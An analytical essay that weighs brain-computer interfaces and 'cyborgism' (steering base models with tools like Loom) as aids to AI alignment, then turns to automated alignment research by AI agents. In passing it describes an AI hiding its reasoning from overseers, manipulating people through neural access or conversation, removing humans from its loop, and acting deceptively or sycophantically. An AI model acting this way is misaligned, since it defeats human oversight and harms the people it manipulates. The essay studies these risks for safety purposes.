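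In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, doubted that communication was the problem. He argued that people are limited by how fast they think, and that a helpful AI can understand them well through speech. He thought large gains would also be hard to achieve in adults, because much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development. Even successful enhancement would keep people level with AGI for only "a few weeks or months", because AI would keep improving while brains did not. Any benefit would have to come earlier, through better decisions about the first AGI systems.

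Research on human information processing gives Shulman some support. In 2024, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, but human behaviour expresses only about 10. They argued that many BCIs could therefore be simpler, and that spoken language might often be enough.

Paradromics, a company that makes high-capacity implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, disputed this in *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*. It calculated that movement alone requires 465 bits a second:

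14 groups of joints × log₂ 10 bits for 10 possible positions × 10 samples a second ≈ 465.

The arithmetic is correct, but it treats every position as equally likely and unrelated to the previous one. Real movements are smooth and coordinated, so they carry less information. Paradromics also argued that patients want to experience life, not just complete tasks, and that describing the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it. That is a good reason to build high-capacity implants for patients, but it doesn't show that researchers would think better with them.

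Capacity may matter less than it seems. Suppose a 500-page textbook has 1.25 million characters, each carrying about one bit. At 10 bits a second, a person could take it all in in about 35 hours. Yet mastering a difficult textbook can take a year, so most of that time must go to something other than receiving the words. To speed up learning much, telepathy would have to shorten the work of understanding. Zheng and Meister's 10-bit estimate doesn't show whether it would, because the estimate describes people without implants.

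### Keeping up with a faster AI

An overseer, unlike a researcher, may need to follow what an AI is doing more than to have new ideas. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (niplav, 2021) collects arguments on both sides. One argument in favour is that an overseer with a BCI might follow an AI's reasoning in real time and spot undesirable thoughts, including attempts to hide its reasoning. Another is that people might replace the parts of an AI most likely to go wrong. For example, the AI could handle short-term planning while people with implants made the long-term plans.

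To follow an AI's reasoning in real time, researchers would first have to translate its internal computations into something a person can understand. This is already a major research problem, and an implant would not solve it. If researchers did solve it, they could also have software check the translated reasoning and show people only the suspicious parts.

Human planning would at least change who makes the important decisions, but the AI would have to wait for those decisions. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes, so a system with a human planner could lose to a rival without one.

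niplav gives the most weight to the argument that BCIs offer faster interaction but no new kind. A person at a keyboard can already give feedback, inspect a neural network or analyse an AI's behaviour. If an implant makes that person twice as fast, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable.

A constant advantage can still delay the point at which people fall behind AI. If AI capability doubles every d months, making people k times faster means they fall behind d × log₂ k months later. With an assumed doubling time of six months, a twofold gain adds six months and an eightfold gain adds 18. The delay could matter if people used it to finish important safety work, but it would not let them supervise AI indefinitely.

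### Who else would benefit?

Researchers who make AI more capable could use the same implants. niplav argues that if BCIs increased intelligence but not wisdom, their widespread use would bring no net benefit on average. The exception would be if a company with a strong lead supplied implants only to alignment organisations. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* discusses the same concern about human intelligence amplification in general.

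The outside-network plan could bring dangerous AI closer before anyone receives an implant. Its central scientific problem is working out how the brain decides which connections to change. The plan's author believes that solving this would probably accelerate AI development, and that researchers should not publish the answer.

Enhanced people could be dangerous too. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* (2026) argues that they would still be easier to align than AI, because they start with human values and can observe some of their own thinking. The outside network would regularly convert its activity back into patterns the brain recognises, so the person could keep observing it. The proposal is to select people with long records of helping others and enhance several at once, so no single person's oddities decide the outcome.

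These precautions still require a lot of trust. The author has no good answer yet for which algorithm would greatly improve thinking while preserving this self-knowledge, and no tools for predicting some of the ways values might change. One commenter wanted to select people who had kept promises to their own detriment without expecting a reward, because general kindness could turn into a philosophy that no longer protects existing people. The author agreed that this mattered but had no principled way to select for it. A person's record with ordinary abilities may also be a poor guide to how they would behave with extraordinary ones.

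### Connecting a brain to an AI nobody trusts

Merge proposals go further by joining the person to the AI. In a 2017 essay on Neuralink that niplav discusses, the writer Tim Urban says Musk imagines the AI as another layer of the mind. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and Musk thinks they would come to regard the AI's ideas as their own in the same way. niplav objects that the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion and motivation, is not a more intelligent agent with different goals. An AI's plans could also feel like a person's own without serving that person's interests.

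Writing to the brain makes the danger worse. People have some natural defences against manipulation through speech because they have always faced it from other people, but niplav sees no reason to expect similar defences against direct stimulation. An AI with different goals from the human's would also have a reason to remove the human from the system if they could interfere. niplav assumes the AI tries to maximise a fixed goal. An AI unsure what people want, like the robot in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, would have some reason to keep the person involved.

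Shulman extended these worries in an argument that a commenter quoted under niplav's post. It holds that creating aligned AGI through a BCI "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with", so the link is superfluous. Nobody should give an unaligned AI access to their brain, and if the AI is already aligned, the main problem is solved and the AI could design the BCI later if people still wanted one.

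The dilemma is a strong objection to merging with an advanced AI, but a weaker one to devices that only read the brain. A brain recording used as an approval signal is meant to help train a model that is not yet aligned, and the model needs no access to the person's brain while they produce the signal. Shulman, too, thought brain reading might be useful for checking whether American and Chinese leaders were telling the truth about an AGI treaty. The dilemma also applies only partly to the outside network, because the network would learn from one person's brain and would not begin as a separate AI with its own goals. But it could still develop unwanted behaviour, and it would be able to write to the brain.

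niplav agrees that read-only access removes the risk of direct neural takeover, but notes that an AI could use the recordings to learn about human psychology more quickly. If it also talks to the person through a screen, it could observe how they react to each message and adjust the next one. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping live recordings away from the AI and using them only later, in training.

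In another LessWrong discussion, about a story in which an AI manipulates someone through text alone, participants disagreed about whether an implant might instead protect people from manipulation. One asked how direct access to the brain could possibly help. Another suggested an implant that greatly increased a person's awareness of their own mind. It could alert the person when a conversation was stirring up motives they would not endorse on reflection, and might keep working when strong emotion overwhelmed ordinary self-awareness. A third replied that a higher-capacity connection would give the AI more information for modeling the person.

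Both could be right, depending on who receives the data. A warning device separate from the AI could help without giving the AI any data, but it would need to be very accurate. Suppose one conversation in 100 is manipulative, and the device correctly classifies 81% of each kind, manipulative and harmless, which is the accuracy Zhang and colleagues achieved for satisfaction with images. In 10,000 conversations, it would catch 81 of the 100 manipulative ones and raise 1,881 false alarms, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. To train it, researchers would also need recordings of people being manipulated without noticing.

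## Does cyborgism offer the same benefits without an implant?

Cyborgism starts with ordinary software, whereas merge proposals assume that joining a person closely to an AI requires access to the brain. In *Cyborgism*, a LessWrong post from February 2023, Nicholas Kees and the writer known as Janus proposed that alignment researchers learn to steer a language model so closely that it works like an extension of their thinking. They offered this as an alternative to OpenAI's plan to have AI research assistants do more and more alignment work while people supervised them.

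### Why use a model without goals?

The proposal relies on base models, which developers have trained only to predict text and not yet tuned to act as assistants. Kees and Janus call such a model a simulator. It takes the text so far, gives each possible next word or word fragment a probability, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. The text may include a character with goals, but the model isn't trying to reach any outcome. If a chess player in a story is losing, the model predicts a move that a losing player would plausibly make, whether or not that move helps the player win.

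An agent, by contrast, chooses its actions to achieve something. Kees and Janus thought base models lacked four abilities an agent needs: sticking to a goal, staying coherent over a long text, keeping track of the real world, and behaving reliably. Companies treated these gaps as faults to fix, but Kees and Janus thought fixing them would mean AI could take control from people sooner. They also thought there would be little time to benefit from the improved AI, because an assistant good enough to transform research would probably be close to becoming a threat. They gave the same warning about AI that only follows orders or answers questions, since it needs most of the same abilities.

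Kees and Janus wanted the person to supply the goals and the model to supply variety. An easily diverted model can follow any line of thought, and one with erratic output occasionally writes something excellent. They preferred to do without RLHF because it tends to cause mode collapse, in which a model gives much the same answer every time. One commenter thought they dismissed tuning too quickly, arguing that a base model that writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" is wrong about the world and that a researcher should want that fixed too.

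### How Loom works

Janus built an interface called Loom for steering base models:

1. The person writes an opening.
2. The model writes several continuations.
3. The person picks one, and can edit it.
4. The model writes several continuations of the chosen text, and so on.

Loom keeps the rejected continuations as branches of a tree, so the person can go back and try another. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a May 2023 guide by Kees and two co-writers, points out that picking a branch influences the model even if the person types nothing, because the chosen text becomes part of the model's input.

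A person who steers by choosing among N continuations supplies at most log₂ N bits of information per choice. That is 2.3 bits for 5 continuations and 6.6 bits for 100, and less if the person was likely to pick a particular one anyway. A 100-word paragraph has about 600 characters, or about 600 bits at one bit per character, so someone who picks one paragraph out of five has supplied less than 1% of its information.

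Even in a long session, the human adds little information. The longest branch Janus describes runs to about 300 pages. If Janus had made four choices a page, each among five continuations, those choices would total about 2,800 bits, or roughly the information in one page of typing. So when Kees and Janus write that "the human is the only one steering", they mean that only the human's preferences direct the text towards a goal, not that the human supplies most of the content.

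A person who picks among continuations also can't find an idea that the model never writes. If one continuation in 100 contains a useful idea, a batch of 5 will include at least one 5% of the time, and a batch of 100 will 63% of the time. But 100 continuations of 100 words each take about 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a better model would help more than reading more continuations.

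### What Janus got out of it

*Cyborgism* ends with Janus's account of using GPT-3, beginning in 2020 with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. For about six months Janus used the model intensively, at first for hours a day, generating anywhere from a few to about 100 continuations at a time. The largest tree of continuations was around 10,000 pages long. Janus used the method to explore new concepts, draft Alignment Forum posts and stage discussions between simulated alignment researchers.

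Janus admits that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the model was too weak and the research is hard. The benefits were indirect. Janus wrote about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to reason in steps) in 2020, two years before it became widely known. Janus also says the practice made it possible to notice oddities such as mode collapse.

This is decent evidence that people learn about models by spending hundreds of hours with one. It is much weaker evidence that Loom helps, because someone who spent as long with GPT-3 in a plainer interface might have noticed the same things. Kees and Janus concede that most of their evidence is anecdotal.

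### From text to brain recordings

The connection to BCIs comes at the end of a longer path, which Kees and Janus label "extremely speculative". They suggest that the brain learns mainly by predicting what comes next, and so contains a simulator somewhat like GPT. They say they know very little about the brain, and call the likeness to GPT the most tenuous part of the argument. If it holds, people could gradually join the two simulators into a "neocortex prosthesis", an artificial addition to the outer layer of the brain:

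1. People learn to use the model as they use their own imagination, for instance to hear what an absent colleague might object.
2. Better software, such as Loom, makes this faster and easier.
3. Developers adjust the model using data from these sessions, perhaps making a personal version for each user.
4. People share their personal models with each other, forming "hiveminds".
5. Hardware records brain activity, for example with EEG, and the model receives it as a prompt alongside the text. Eye tracking could add more, and augmented reality could show information to the user.

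Only the fifth step needs a BCI, and current EEG would add little to it. The best decoder in the EEG experiments correctly identified whether a person liked an image 81% of the time, which yields about 0.29 bits per judgement. If it worked equally well on text and read the person's reaction to each of five continuations, it would supply at most about 1.5 bits, less than the 2.3 bits the person supplies by picking one. EEG could still save the person from having to click, or detect interest in a branch that the person went on to reject.

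Members of the cyborgism project used the term "hard cyborgism" for versions that add hardware, such as virtual reality, speech interfaces or a BCI. In a comment on *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, one member said they had looked into it briefly and concluded that there wasn't enough time to make much progress before advanced AI arrived. Implants for researchers face the same time constraint.

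### Can anyone tell who is in control?

In a comment on *Cyborgism*, the AI researcher David Krueger wrote that the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to say whether a person remains in control of the cyborg they have become part of. Another commenter agreed that this mattered but asked why it was worse for cyborgs than for other systems with a person in the loop. The commenter added that the project's whole purpose was to find arrangements in which the person stays fully in control.

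Other comments suggest how someone could lose control without noticing. One user of a similar tool had reached a state with no barrier between their thoughts and the generated text, and warned that this left them open to being hurt by what the characters said. Janus had experienced the same loss of separation and had designed interfaces to encourage it. But Janus found that seeing several continuations side by side weakened their emotional effect by showing how arbitrary each one was.

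Another commenter was enthusiastic about cyborgism but thought it was false to say, without qualification, that the human does the steering, because a simulated character can seem to pursue its own goals and the model shapes the text between human choices. A third thought the most likely failure was that new goals would develop that neither the person nor the model had at the start. This commenter still considered that easier to deal with than a misaligned agent, because it would happen gradually and the slowness of the human part would limit the damage.

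Krueger's objection is good, and the replies don't answer it. Researchers could test part of it by giving people with opposing views the same model and the same opening, then seeing whether they reach different conclusions. If the conclusions were similar, the model would be influencing its users more than they thought. The test would get harder to pass as models improved. Shulman, in his comment on *We have to Upgrade*, expected that improvement to turn human-AI cyborgs into "basically AI systems".

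### Helping the wrong researchers

People who make AI more capable could use the same tools. Kees and Janus call this the weakest part of their plan. They hoped that language models might help alignment research more than capabilities research, because alignment research is wordier and more philosophical. They also suggested avoiding public demonstrations, keeping the code private and limiting access. But they expected these barriers to become less effective as the tools became more useful, and wrote that researchers must be willing to shut the project down.

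The tools could also directly help people build agents. Kees and Janus compare this to designing a missile, where better aiming equipment helps the person firing it, but the biggest gain comes from making the missile steer itself. Similarly, records of people choosing branches in Loom would be good training data for an AI that chooses branches itself. People therefore have a reason to automate the human contribution that makes cyborgism safe.

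### How much faster could a researcher work?

One commenter objected that the human would hold everything up, and appealed to Amdahl's law. If tools make a fraction p of a job s times faster and leave the rest unchanged, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

If a model takes over a fraction p of a researcher's work, the researcher can become at most 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as fast, even if the model's part takes no time at all. That limit is twice as fast if the model does half the work, and ten times as fast if it does 90%.

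The commenter would be "very surprised" if cyborgism made research even 50% faster. If 50% is the limit however good the tools are, they can accelerate at most a third of the work, because 1 ÷ (1 − p) = 1.5 gives p = 1/3, where p is the share of work accelerated. If the tools only doubled the speed of the work they were used for, researchers would need to use them on two-thirds of it to get a 50% gain. The commenter gave no measurements for either case.

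One person who replied accepted that AI working alone would eventually win, but wanted to keep people involved for as long as possible. Kees and Janus agreed that doing the same things faster "will only buy us so much". They hoped instead that people and models together could do kinds of thinking that neither could do alone. Amdahl's law doesn't apply to such thinking, because it compares two ways of doing the same job. So far, there is no clear example of such thinking in alignment research.

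### Teams may lead only for a while

*Cyborg Periods*, a post from the ACS research group later the same month, treated this disagreement as a matter of timing. In its account, each field starts in a human period, when people outperform AI. A cyborg period follows, when teams of people and AI outperform either alone. In some fields, AI eventually becomes so strong that people add nothing or get in the way. The post placed programming in the cyborg period and alignment research in the human period.

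In the comments, one contributor proposed a test based on how best to spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period, all of it should go to people, and in the AI period, all of it should go to AI. In the cyborg period, some should go to each, even if the price of either changed tenfold.

One reader disputed the post's use of chess as an example of a field in the AI period, arguing that a person can always play the engine's move, so a human-engine team should never do worse than the engine alone. The reply was that a team that only copies the engine does no better than the engine. If a million dollars of extra computing power would improve play more than a top human could, chess has entered the AI period for practical purposes. By this standard, a person can have the final say without contributing anything.

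A short cyborg period could still matter a great deal because, according to the post, many of the key decisions about deploying AI will probably be made during it, when people have more power than before and a clearer idea of what advanced AI looks like. The post recommends practising now, in the fields where automation has gone furthest.

### Later tools and the move away from base models

*The Compleat Cybornaut* made the method more practical and clarified its limits. It distinguishes tasks that tolerate drift, such as writing fiction, from those that don't, such as writing scientific papers. An unplanned turn can improve a story, but one false claim in a paper can lead a base model to continue in the style of a bad paper. According to the guide, technical alignment research "probably" doesn't tolerate drift either, which is a difficulty for cyborgism because it is meant to speed up that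 research. The guide describes related jobs, such as reviewing literature, as more promising, and suggests exploring with a base model before developing the best ideas with a tuned one.

The guide also predicted that companies would release fewer of their best models in base form. A commenter pointed out that Sam Altman seemed to have promised researchers access to the base version of GPT-4, and asked applicants to report whether they got it. The prediction has largely held. Leading companies mostly sell tuned models, so people who want a base model usually have to use one with openly released weights.

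The project's next tool relied on base models much less. *Pantheon Interface* (2024), by Kees and Sofia Vanhanen, describes an app in which a person types a stream of thoughts and AI characters called daemons respond with questions and comments. This reverses the roles in Loom, where the person prompts the model. Kees and Vanhanen planned to build the daemons from base models, but the output degraded into "chaotic nonsense" when the input was unlike the daemons' original prompts. The daemons therefore run on a tuned chat model, and a base model only suggests what the user might write next.

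Pantheon also handles steering differently from Loom, because the model rather than the person selects which outputs to use. The person still does all the writing. Each daemon drafts a long list of comments and selects one to show. One user looked at the drafts and preferred several of the rejected ones. According to the reply, the daemons favoured surprising comments because mode collapse otherwise made them repeat themselves. Kees and Vanhanen released the code openly after judging that the possible harms were small.

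Since then, people have used the word for a looser set of interests. The Alignment Forum's *Cyborgism* sequence has six posts, all from 2023. LessWrong's *Cyborgism* tag includes newer work on interface design and conversation tools, and a warning about relying on language models while thinking. Posts from 2025 and 2026 that link to the original post discuss topics such as knowledge management with AI, tools for human reasoning and the experience of digital minds. None of the posts about tools reports a controlled test of whether they improve alignment research.

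### Agents now do some of the research

Meanwhile, companies built the agents that Kees and Janus hoped to avoid, and began using them for alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The researchers scored each method by how much of the performance gap it closed between the weaker model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that nine agents working in parallel closed 97% of the gap after 800 combined hours of research, at a cost of about $18,000.

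*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, extended this to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Agents devised training methods and data, tested them on public benchmarks and tried again. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to design methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

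That comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods while each person had to submit one without trying it. But Chen and colleagues also found that starting the agents from the human researchers' ideas brought no improvement, so by the $1,000 test, paying for those ideas would have been a waste. For problems with a clear benchmark, part of alignment research seems to have moved from the human period to the AI period in about three years, with little sign of a cyborg period in between. People still chose the ten failures and decided how to measure them.

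People at the leading companies expect the change to reach well beyond alignment. According to Lermen (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI research and development would happen with no human involvement by the end of that year. If that happens, people have perhaps two years left to steer this work as cyborgs.

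Several of the 2023 premises therefore look weaker now. Kees and Janus expected language models to remain poor substitutes for researchers, except on very narrow tasks, until they were close to being an existential threat. Agents now do useful research on a range of measurable problems, though people still dispute how close they are to being that dangerous. Avoiding work on agents made sense if it would delay them, but other people built them anyway, so a small group's restraint achieves less than it might have. A tool like Loom also adds less to the dual-use risk now that companies have much stronger tools of their own.

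The description of base models as simulators has held up better, but fewer people use base models. The case for human steering may even be stronger. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing but mistaken case that a model is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Much alignment research consists of "fuzzy tasks" with no benchmark to check against, and people and agents could miss the same errors. A researcher who had guided every step might catch some of them. But a person reading every paragraph can't keep up with agents that do 800 hours of research in a few days, so the researcher would have to choose which steps to follow closely.
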